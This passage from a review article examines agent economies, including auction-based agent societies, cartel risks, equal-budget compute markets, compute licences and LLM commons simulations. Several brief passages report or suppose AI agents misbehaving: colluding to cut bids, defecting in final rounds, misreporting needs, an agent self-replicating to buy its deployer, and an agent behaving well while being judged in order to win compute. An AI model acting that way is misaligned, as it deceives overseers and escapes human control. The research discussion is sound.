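| MATH, reward × 0.2 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| MATH, reward × 4 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| Finance, complete agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Finance, full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Finance, no auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Finance, no exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Finance, no exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |

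Qi and colleagues call the 57.0% on MATH the "best-run accuracy". The economy's mean is 43.9%, 8 points below the complete agent. If 57.0% is literally the best run, a typical run does worse than a single agent, which is the opposite of the headline result.

On a more favourable reading, the mean may understate what a fully trained group can do, because it may include early checkpoints at which the agents had learned very little. The researchers took the mean and the best over checkpoints saved during training for their science benchmark, and they may have done the same here. The learning curve for MATH fits this reading, since it ends at about 57%. So does the finance benchmark, where the headline figure of 60% comes from the end of training and is lower than the best of 65%.

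The results by difficulty don't quite fit either reading. The Llama agents finished at roughly 55–70% on the three easiest levels and about 20% on the hardest. If all five levels count equally, an overall 57% requires an average of about 66% on the first four, which seems too high because the fourth should be harder than the first three. The test set may weight easy problems more heavily, but the gap is large enough to make the 57% hard to interpret.

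The 51.9% baseline is also imperfect because it is an officially reported score, not a run by the same researchers under matched conditions. A group also makes several model calls for each problem, which a single agent could use to check its own work. The team still plans to compare the two approaches with equal computing budgets, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute. The MATH results so far show that training greatly improved a group of restricted agents, but not that such a group beats one unrestricted agent.

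On the finance benchmark, the economy's mean is above the complete agent's, but the test had only 20 tasks. The economy's final score of 60% is two tasks better than the strongest competitors' 50%. Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one task, while removing exploitation lowered it by 19 and removing exploration by 26.5. Most of the benefit in this domain therefore seems to come from copying good agents and repairing bad ones, and little from auctioning turns.

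Without exploration, the group's mean score was 26%, also far below the 45% it scored before any training. Agents still went bankrupt in that version, and new agents were made by copying successful ones. These copies may have crowded out agents with other tools that the group needed. If so, concentration on the current winners made the group worse at its task.

Results on other tasks agree with the main result but vary in strength. The economy scored about 9% better on energy use and delay than a complete agent on the same model when designing mappings for a computer chip. When the task was to cut data-transfer costs between cloud regions, the economy averaged a cost of 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for a single evolving coding agent and 999 for the best of many attempts by a group that did not evolve. The comparison with the non-evolving group is the most informative because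 it separates the effect of selection from the effect of having several agents and many tries.

### The generalist that did not take over

A market that rewards success could end with one agent winning every auction. Qi and colleagues tested this on the finance benchmark by adding a generalist with access to all four tools. The number of generalists grew briefly around the 11th and 12th training tasks, then fell back to one and stayed there. The specialists in company filings and in web search multiplied to roughly five to eight agents late in training.

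The researchers attribute this to how the prompts evolved. After an agent failed, the system added a correction to that agent's prompt. A filings specialist kept making similar mistakes, so its prompt became a precise list of checks, such as matching the fiscal year and telling company totals from segment figures. The generalist could work on any step, but it made mistakes of every kind and its prompt accumulated general advice to be careful, so some specialist was better prepared for most steps.

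This result is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one domain with 30 training tasks, and John says the societies tested so far had 10 to 17 agents. All the agents also ran on the same frozen model, so the generalist had more tools than its rivals but no more ability. In practice, people who worry about monopoly usually worry that one participant has a better model or more money.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) provides some evidence on mixed models from a simulated labour market. Over ten runs, the two leading models each held about 15% of the market, which is far from a monopoly. GPT-OSS-120B reached the top by underbidding its rivals, while Gemini-2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to build a reputation. However, agents in that market compete to do jobs for pay and do not buy turns within a shared task.

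How concentrated an economy appears also depends on what one counts. The generalist test tracked the number of agents of each type, which can differ from the share of turns they win. If an agent's descendants count as one family, Economy of Minds can become quite concentrated. In a training run on scientific questions, descendants of a single executor agent accounted for nine of the eleven successful tasks. As that family's prompts came to include checks that a separate verifier used to perform, the verifier's trigger fired less often and some chains shrank to three turns.

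The experiment's rules already limited this concentration. In the science task, no role could act twice in a row, and only one role could give the final answer. Similar limits might help in other agent economies, but they make it harder to tell how much of the division of labour came from the market.

The mechanism's main protection against monopoly is the entry of new agents, since no incumbent can bid high enough to keep a newcomer out of its first auction. This protection depends on where newcomers come from. If the system creates them mostly by copying the richest agent, most newcomers belong to that agent's family, and the right to act passes from parent to child. The published algorithm also stops adding agents when the population reaches its maximum size. If one family fills every place, no other agent can enter until rent or a loss removes one of its members.

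### Cartels and internal payments

Bankruptcy is a good defence against a single agent that bids more than its work is worth. Qi and colleagues prove that such an agent disappears in finite time, because it loses money when it wins and pays rent when it doesn't. The result is weaker for agents that cooperate. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel's combined wealth changes only through its dealings with everyone else:

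$$\Delta W_{\text{cartel}} = R + P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}} - H$$

Here $R$ is the reward its members collect, $P_{\text{in}}$ is what outsiders pay to take over from members, $P_{\text{out}}$ is what members pay to take over from outsiders, and $H$ is what members pay the house. If every group of members that could survive loses money by this accounting, the whole cartel eventually goes bankrupt. Otherwise it may persist, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it may even become a monopoly.

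In the failed task from the earlier example, suppose that the first two agents form a cartel. The payment of 5 between them cancels, so they pay 2 to the house, receive 7 from the outsider who acts last, and make a profit of 5 even though the task earned nothing. They can repeat this for as long as outsiders compete to take over from them. If all of those outsiders go bankrupt, the next newcomer faces no competing bid and bids near zero, and the cartel loses its income.

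A cartel that holds all three turns doesn't need outside buyers. When the task succeeds, it collects 10, pays 2 and makes 8, whatever its members pay each other. If they can coordinate their bids and share the proceeds, the last member can bid 70 instead of 7 at no cost to the group. The rule that lets every newcomer in at a slightly higher price then works in the cartel's favour, because a newcomer that outbids this member must pay more than 70 for a reward of 10 and goes bankrupt almost at once.

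This scheme would fail in Economy of Minds as released, because agents can neither change their bids nor send each other money outside the payment chain. The lemma covers a wider class of systems in which they can do both. Frozen bids are therefore more valuable than their effect on accuracy suggests, and a designer who lets agents set their own bids would need another defence against cartels. The lemma does not establish whether language models would form such cartels. Finding that out requires experiments on collusion in markets.

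### Dispersed knowledge and central control

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an entire economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, recount Hayek's 1945 reply, which defended markets on the grounds that nobody could ever assemble this information. Much of it is local and short-lived, like a shopkeeper's knowledge of surplus stock or a half-empty truck, and much of it is hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have the knowledge, since they can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices.

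Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this case in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process far more data than any human planner could. In their model, two local managers and a headquarters each invest effort, then divide the output according to the Shapley value, a standard bargaining formula. Central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by $\lambda \ge 1$. A manager who owns the local asset could get a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncoordinated return by working alone.

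Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's return on extra effort is proportional to $\lambda/6$ if headquarters owns the assets and to $1/6 + \alpha/2$ if the managers do. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore better whenever

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, coordination has to raise returns by more than 60%. This threshold applies only if managers can pass on what they know. If they cannot, headquarters gains nothing from holding an asset without its manager, and local ownership is always better, as Hayek thought.

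A limit on how much headquarters can process has a similar effect. With $N$ managers and a headquarters that can handle $K$ of their assets, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten managers and $\alpha$ again at 0.2, $\lambda$ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two assets, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. The model therefore predicts that AI will bring larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

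Most of the evidence for this so far comes from older technology. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, after which managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. Independent single-location shops accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. These cases show that easier access to information can centralise decisions, though other causes probably contributed, and none of them involves AI agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list factors that favour decentralised decisions, such as rare situations with little data, laws that require human oversight, and delays in communication. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself because a signal takes at least four minutes for a round trip.

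In Economy of Minds, agents with partial abilities coordinated through prices and did about as well as complete ones. This is weaker evidence for Hayek's view than it first appears, because the experimenters had dispersed the agents' knowledge themselves. Every agent ran on the same model, and its special skill was a few lines of text or access to a tool, which anyone could easily have copied to a central agent. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, this knowledge was fully transferable.

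The generalist test gives more evidence about the limit on processing. One agent had every tool and still did worse than specialists, apparently because a single prompt could not hold good instructions for every kind of step. Stronger models may have less trouble with this, and the researchers deliberately chose weak ones for MATH. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which groups of language-model agents often failed to beat a good single agent. The planned comparison at equal computing budgets would help settle how far that still holds.

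Hayek's argument also depends on traders who respond sensibly to prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, with language models in place of human subjects. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than among people or not at all, and the markets allocated goods less efficiently. Behaviour differed widely between model families and between buyers and sellers. Economy of Minds avoids this weakness by not letting its agents bid for themselves, so its success is little evidence for markets in which agents do.

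A market among agents can also be centrally owned. Qi and colleagues study which agent takes the next step in a task, whereas Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study who owns the assets and makes the final decisions. One company could run thousands of agents through auctions while keeping all the earnings, setting the rent and choosing which agents to copy. John notes that humans still design the rules in the current system. Chloe Su, one of the system's developers, hopes that future agents will propose changes to those rules, which would give the agents some control over how the market works.

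## Equal budgets and proportional shares of compute

In an auction, an agent can lose a resource that it would have used better than the winner because it has less money. To remove that disadvantage, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that every user start with the same amount of a special agent currency. The users' agents would spend it on shared resources such as processor time, private datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of a queue. Because the currency is given to each user rather than each agent, someone who runs fifty agents would have no more to spend than someone who runs one.

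In the paper's proposed market, users would authorise their agents to bid, large bids might need a second approval, and the issuer could release new credits at intervals so that spending follows people's changing priorities. The paper contains no formal model or test of this market. The central idea comes from a thought experiment about people, which philosophers and economists have studied for decades.

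### Dworkin's auction

In a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island and want to divide its resources equally. They cannot hand out identical bundles, because some things, such as a milking cow, cannot be divided. Even if identical bundles were possible, they would suit some people's tastes much better than others'.

Dworkin therefore gives each survivor the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake. An auctioneer proposes a price for every lot, the survivors say what they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Anyone may then change a bid or ask for a lot to be divided, and the process repeats until everyone is content.

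The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Everyone faces the same prices with the same number of shells, so a survivor who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same test to users and count any unspent currency as part of the bundle.

Dworkin wanted people's shares to reflect their choices but not their luck in natural advantages. Tomašev and colleagues hope equal budgets would do the same for agents. A user who cares a lot about compute could get more of it by giving up other things, but owning a better agent would not bring a larger share. Equal budgets can probably allow that trade, but preventing a better agent from bringing its owner a larger share is much harder.

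### Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes

Economists call the outcome of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of a price for each resource and an allocation. All participants have the same budget, each buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford, and total purchases equal the supply.

Suppose a pool contains one unit of compute and one unit of data access, both divisible. User A gets 3 units of utility from all the compute and 1 from all the data. User B's values are the reverse.

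| Rule | Price of compute | Price of data | A receives | B receives | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | none | none | half of each | half of each | 2 | 2 |
| Budgets of 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | all the compute | all the data | 3 | 3 |
| Budgets of 9 and 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | all the compute, 60% of the data | 40% of the data | 3.6 | 1.2 |

With equal budgets, each user spends everything on the resource it values more, and both do better than under an even split. More generally, equal budgets leave no user worse off than an even split, as long as each user buys what is best for it at the going prices. An equal share of every resource costs exactly one user's budget, so each user can afford the even split and will buy something else only if it prefers that.

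With budgets of 9 and 1, A buys all the compute and has credits left over for data. It buys data until a credit brings it the same utility from either resource, which happens when compute costs three times as much as data. B gets less than an even split would have given it. B also envies A, because it would get a utility of 2.8 from A's bundle and gets 1.2 from its own. Total utility falls from 6 to 4.8.

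A market equilibrium may not exist when a resource cannot be divided. If two users with equal budgets both want a single priority slot, no price leaves exactly one buyer, because either both can afford it or neither can. A designer could sell the slot by the minute or break the tie at random, though the loser of a random draw may well envy the winner.

### Shares in proportion to bids

Dworkin's auctioneer has to search for the right prices. The Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for sharing the capacity of a communications network, needs no search. Each agent $i$ submits a bid $x_i$, pays it, and receives a share of the resource equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids:

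$$s_i = \frac{x_i}{X}, \qquad X = \sum_{j} x_j$$

If agents take the price as given, this rule divides the resource efficiently. But an agent with a large share can see that its own bid pushes up the price, and it then has a reason to hold back. Suppose two agents value the whole resource at 2 and 1, and each tries to maximise the value of its share minus its bid. An agent with value $v_i$ stops raising its bid when

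$$v_i(1 - s_i) = X$$

Both agents face the same $X$, so $2(1 - s_1) = 1 - s_2$. Since the shares add up to 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3, with bids of 4/9 and 2/9. The resource then produces $2 \times 2/3 + 1 \times 1/3 = 5/3$, compared with 2 if the first agent received all of it.

That is a loss of one sixth. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the loss cannot exceed 25%, however many agents take part, provided extra units are never worth more to an agent than earlier ones. In the worst case, one agent values the whole resource at 1 and a vast number of small agents each value it at 1/2. The first agent takes half of the resource and the others share the rest, so the total value is 3/4 out of a possible 1.

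These figures assume that agents value the money they do not spend. Credits that expire have no other use, so if there is only one resource, every agent should bid its whole budget. Equal budgets then give equal shares, whatever the resource is worth to each agent. In the example, the total value would be 1.5, lower than the 5/3 from ordinary bidding. With equal credits, an agent's bid can indicate how much it wants a resource only if the agent could have spent the credits on another resource or on the same one on another day.

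When the rule allocates both compute and data, A puts three quarters of its budget on compute and one quarter on data in equilibrium, and B does the reverse. Each ends up with a utility of 2.5, compared with 2 from an even split and 3 from Dworkin's auctioneer. The users do not specialise completely because, if only A bid on compute, A could win all of it with a tiny bid and spend the rest of its budget competing for data.

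### Language models in Kelly's game

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play the Kelly mechanism for ten rounds. Each agent ran in its own session and could not see the other's reasoning or how much it valued the resource. When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on the equilibrium bids.

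Under a second prompt, the agents' goal was the highest total profit over all ten rounds. The prompt included an explanation that if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, the shares stay the same and everyone pays less. It also included advice to signal with a low bid, match a rival that bids low, and punish one that bids high. The published figures fit two agents that each value the whole resource at 2. The following table shows the agent's profit for several pairs of bids.

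| Agent's bid | Rival's bid | Agent's share | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equilibrium) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 78% | 1.21 |

In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first agent got less of the resource than before but made more profit, and it decided to keep bidding 0.1 so that the other might match it. Over three successive runs, the pair approached the highest joint profit. Each agent could gain by cheating, and the last row of the table gives roughly the most it could make in one round by exploiting a rival that bids 0.1.

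This is weak evidence that language models cooperate unprompted, because the prompt included advice on how to cooperate. When agents had the ten-round goal without the advice, they changed their bids slowly and the outcome depended on their random opening moves. When Yao and colleagues didn't mention how long the game would last, behaviour became unstable and varied by model.

Cooperation in this game also only reduces the bidders' payments. Each agent gets half of the resource at both the equilibrium bids and the low ones, so the resource produces no more value. If the payments go to a public fund, the fund loses what the agents save. The advice would not fix the mechanism's real inefficiency either. If agents with values of 2 and 1 cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the loss of one sixth would remain. Yao and colleagues found that the agents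 reasoned a good deal about fairness and tended to move towards one another's bids. With unequal values, identical bids would split the resource evenly and increase the loss.

Low bids are probably hard to sustain in a large market. A newcomer that bids 0.2 against two agents at 0.1 gets half the resource. In trials with more than two agents, the models cooperated when they could see each bid, but when they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint result, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. A compute market with thousands of users would presumably publish little more than a price.

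Knowing which round is last can also weaken cooperation. In the paper's second game, agents choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers everyone's profit per unit. One agent produced the cooperative amount, 3.75, until round 9, when it increased its output to 4.5. In the final round it produced 5.25.

### A fair share without prices

Some computing clusters divide several resources fairly without a currency. In 2011 Ali Ghodsi, Matei Zaharia and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness for users whose tasks need processors and memory in fixed proportions. A user's dominant resource is the one for which its share of the total supply is largest. The rule gives every user the same share of its own dominant resource and makes that share as large as the supply permits.

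Take a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors, at 1/3 of the supply per task. If A runs $a$ tasks and B runs $b$, the rule requires

$$\frac{2a}{9} = \frac{b}{3}$$

The largest solution that fits is three tasks for A and two for B. A uses 3 CPUs and 12 GB, B uses 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. An even split of 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB per user would let A complete only two tasks and B only one.

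If tasks can be fractional, a market with equal budgets would instead let A run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6 on the same cluster. Processors are so scarce here that the market price of memory is close to zero, which favours A because its tasks use mostly memory. B can also gain by lying in this market. If it claims that its tasks need 2 GB each, the price of memory rises, A's tasks become more expensive, and B runs 1.8 tasks instead of 1.6. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that under dominant resource fairness no user can gain by misreporting its needs.

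The main weakness of dominant resource fairness is that it treats every task as equally important. Users can't give up compute at other times to get more for an urgent job, as they could with credits. Dominant resource fairness is probably better for an operator who mostly worries about dishonest requests, and credits are probably better when users' deadlines vary widely. Both rules need a reliable count of people, since a user who registers twice would otherwise receive two shares.

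### Unequal agents with equal money

Agents with equal budgets can still get unequal results, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, and people without an agent cannot take part at all. Dworkin faced a similar problem in his island example, where survivors with equal resources would soon grow unequal if some were more talented. He proposed correcting this through an imaginary insurance market, with taxes paying for the claims.

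An allocation can pass the envy test even when a weaker agent leaves one party much worse off. Suppose B's agent is half as effective as before, so it gets 1.5 units of utility from all the data and would get only 0.5 from all the compute. Equal budgets still give A the compute and B the data, and A now has twice B's utility. The allocation passes because B prefers the data to A's compute. B might reasonably envy A's agent, but Tomašev and colleagues specifically leave the agents themselves out of the auction.

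In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of difference between users: whether they have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Quality includes speed, reliability and access to tools as well as intelligence. These advantages can compound, because a firm with many good agents can test more options and act on the best of them sooner. Even identical agents may produce unequal results, since some people give better instructions than others.

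Equal budgets do more to limit the advantage of having many agents than the advantage of having better ones. If credits are granted per person, an extra agent brings no extra credits, although a user with many agents can still search more lots. The paper by Sharp and colleagues is conceptual and has no new data, but it cites negotiation studies in which a sophisticated company agent consistently outperformed a weaker consumer agent. More optimistically, it suggests that cheap agents may become good enough for most tasks as running costs fall. That would help more with booking a hotel than with negotiating against a better agent, where the outcome depends on relative ability.

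*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines how much agents of different quality get from the same opportunities. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an offer. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each experiment ran five times. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The agent's score was this value minus the price paid.

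When the system showed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score for their customers. Qwen3-14B did badly. In seven trials the researchers checked by hand, its failures included stopping before paying and buying far too much without any basis for choosing.

The ranking of models also depended on how many results the search returned. In the larger restaurant market, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results in an ordinary keyword search from 3 to 100. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how it performs with more reasoning, and newer models may handle long lists better. Most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them,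 but this did not improve its results.

This matters for Dworkin's auction, which works only if bidders can compare many possible bundles. A user whose agent handles long lists badly may do worse in a large market than in a small one, even with the same budget as everyone else. Speed was an even larger source of inequality among sellers. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. If sellers of data or tools faced buyers like these, giving the buyers equal budgets would not help a slow seller with a good product.

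The experiment tests equal budgets only indirectly, because it compares how well customers did under different models, and one customer's purchase did not use up a resource that another needed. The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues concerns scarce resources, where one user's skill could reduce what is left for the others. A proper test would give the same credits to users with strong and weak agents in one auction and measure what each user obtained. Until someone runs that test, equal budgets seem a reasonable way to limit the advantage of wealth, but not of owning a better agent.

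### Credits bought with outside money

Tomašev and colleagues use the word permeability for how far an agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. They argue that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A separate currency with supervised exchange would partly insulate the two economies from each other. It could keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading and also protect equal budgets.

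How much people can exchange dollars for credits without making the allocation less equal depends on what they want. In the compute and data example, suppose A uses dollars to double its budget to 2 credits. Compute then costs 2 and data costs 1, but A still buys only compute and B still buys all the data, so the extra credit only raises the price A pays. The allocation stays the same until A has three times B's budget. Beyond that, A also buys data, and when A has nine times B's budget, B's utility has fallen from 3 to 1.2.

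If both users valued compute and data the same way, there would be no such margin. A user with twice the other's budget would buy two thirds of everything. Demand for processor time is probably similar across many users, so a real market may be closer to this case. Some designers of community currencies (local currencies meant to serve a social goal) want to forbid exchange altogether, while others would allow it up to a fairly low limit.

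A ban on selling credits would be difficult to enforce. One user could pay another in dollars to buy compute and hand it over, or could rent processors outside the shared pool. A ban would also hurt poorer users who may prefer cash to credits. If sales are allowed, everyone may be satisfied with their trades, but compute will gradually collect with richer users. Issuing new credits would make budgets equal again at the start of each period, but it wouldn't equalize what users had already bought.

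In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat argues that permeability is not a single quantity and describes six gates between the two economies: legal standing, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce inputs such as compute and energy, and the labour market. Closing one gate may achieve little if the others are open. For instance, an agent barred from buying credits could still earn dollars in the labour market and buy compute directly.

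Donnat would therefore make access depend on what an agent can do. One of her examples puts a fixed cap on compute for agents that can both direct other agents and update their own behaviour, and requires a human to authorise any increase. Another denies credit to agents that can create sub-agents unless a verified human co-signs. She illustrates the danger with an agent that multiplies itself, borrows against its earnings and buys a majority of the firm that deployed it. The scenario is deliberately extreme, with no disclosure rules or regulators, and the framework has not yet been tested in practice. The framework also requires someone to verify each agent's abilities, which its owner may have reason to understate.

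### Compute licences that people grant or refuse

People can also govern a single agent by controlling its compute. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people affected by a deployed agent decide at regular intervals whether it may run and how much computing it may use. Each person must prove that they are a distinct human, and can contribute a governance currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has no currency and cannot contribute.

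The scheme gives more weight to broad support than to a few large contributions. If the supporters contribute $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the objectors contribute $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the two sides' effective support is

$$S^+ = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{x_i}\right)^2, \qquad S^- = \left(\sum_j \sqrt{z_j}\right)^2$$

Quadratic funding, a method for financing public projects, provides the formula for effective support: add the square roots of the contributions, then square the sum. Five supporters who give 4 each have an effective support of $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$, while one objector who gives 36 has an effective support of 36. The supporters win, although they contributed only 20 in total.

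To start, an agent must have a minimum level of support and lead the objectors by a certain margin. Once it is running, it may continue with a smaller margin. Suppose the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue. The agent in the example has a lead of 64, so it starts. If a second objector gives 4 in the next period, the objectors' support rises to $(6 + 2)^2 = 64$ and the lead falls to 36, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a third objector also gives 4, the two sides are level and the agent stops.

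If the agent wins authorisation, it receives a compute budget $\beta$ that grows with its lead:

$$\beta = \min\big(\Gamma,\ \rho(S^+ - S^-)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ converts support into compute, and $\Gamma$ is a safety ceiling set by outside evaluators, which no amount of support can raise. The budget is a digitally signed licence. The chip counts usage and stops when the budget runs out or the licence expires, so enforcement does not depend on the agent or its owner cooperating. Such hardware so far exists mainly as prototypes.

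Chandra and colleagues do not expect companies to adopt the scheme for commercial reasons. A regulator could require it, or a cooperative could choose it for an agent its members share. In return for adopting it, the deployer would be liable only up to the value of a bond posted in advance, as long as the agent stays within its licence. The scheme suits agents with a definite community, reversible effects and results that someone can check, such as one that allocates power on a city's grid. They rule it out for weapons and for general consumer chatbots.

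The paper proves results about incentives but reports no experiment, and some of the details look doubtful. A single objector who gives 100 can cancel the five supporters' 20, and the scheme doesn't require people to start with equal amounts, so those with more money can still have more influence. Equal grants of the governance currency, as Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent currency, would limit this. The scheme also depends heavily on identity checks, because the objector's 36 would count as 180 if five people each contributed a fifth of it.

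The scheme also discourages objectors who expect to lose from contributing, because it spends their contributions along with everyone else's if the agent wins authorisation. But if the agent then causes harm, only people who contributed to halting it can receive compensation from the bond. A small contribution would be enough to qualify, but a harmed person who did not know about the vote would get nothing.

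Voting on compute still requires trusting whoever holds the key that signs the licences, because they can grant or refuse licences regardless of the vote. Chandra and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the key among several representatives or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian.

They regard manipulation by the agent itself as the central unsolved problem. An agent could win a larger compute budget by behaving well while people are forming an opinion of it, or by persuading them directly. The scheme determines liability by verified outcomes rather than popularity, which should discourage some of this. But the vote comes before the outcome, so a persuasive agent could receive and use compute, up to the safety ceiling, before anyone had checked what it did.

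## A shared resource that can be used up

The agents in the previous sections divided a supply that did not depend on past use. A cluster, for example, has the same number of processors however heavily it was used the day before. A fish stock can be used up because it regrows only from the fish that users leave. Each user keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the later shortage, so a group can destroy a resource that all its members want to keep. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons.

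Much of the research that uses language models to study this problem builds on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. GovSim's main scenario is a fishery.

### The arithmetic of the lake

Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and reveals each agent's catch, and then the agents can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the instructions include no end date, and each agent is told to maximise its long-run income.

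If the agents catch $H_t$ tons in total from a stock of $S_t$, the next month's stock is

$$S_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\ 2(S_t - H_t)\big)$$

The group can therefore take half of the stock every month without shrinking it. A slightly larger catch soon empties the lake.

| Month | Stock if each takes 10 | Left after fishing | Stock if each takes 12 | Left after fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
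| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In the third month the second group wants 60 tons but finds only 40. Its members catch 32 tons each in total, while members of the first group catch 120 each over the 12 months.

One agent can still gain by cheating a little. If it takes 11 tons while the others take 10 each, the stock falls to 98 tons, and the group must catch 2 tons less the next month to restore it. If they split that reduction equally, each agent gives up 0.4 tons, so the cheat gains 0.6 tons overall and the others lose 0.4 tons each. If all five take 11 tons, each gains 1 ton but must then give up 2 to restore the stock.

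### Survival among the 2024 models

GovSim has two other scenarios with the same equations. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
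| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

None of the other models survived a single run, and most of them emptied the resource in the first month.

GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in every run but never the pasture, although the best policy is the same in both. This looks more like a failure to work out the consequences than an unwillingness to share. In separate reasoning tests by Piatti and colleagues, the models that more often chose a sustainable catch on their own also survived much longer in the simulation. Agents can survive and still waste a good deal. GPT-4o's agents caught only 71 tons each in the fishery, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo's.

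Without the monthly discussion, the four best models overused the resource by 22% more. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, and they largely kept to it even though nothing enforced it. Talking may also let an agent that can do the arithmetic tell the others the answer. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

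Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Average survival rose by four months. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku went from collapsing in the first month to surviving every run. However, the added sentence also gave agents the exact catch that would shrink the stock if everyone exceeded it, so the improvement may come from that number rather than the moral question.

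Curvo and colleagues confirmed that large models succeed with or without the prompt and that small ones fail without it, though they did only three runs per setting. A second replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the effect of model size.

### Newer models and a shrinking lake

More recent models do better when the resource is plentiful. In the equal-power version of Borah's game from 2026, four agents made the pool last all 12 rounds in every run with GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and in two of five runs with o4-mini. But agents give up little by holding back in that game, because each also receives a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. Taking one more unit earns an agent \$1 but reduces that share by 75 cents, so overusing the pool gains it only 25 cents per unit in the short run.

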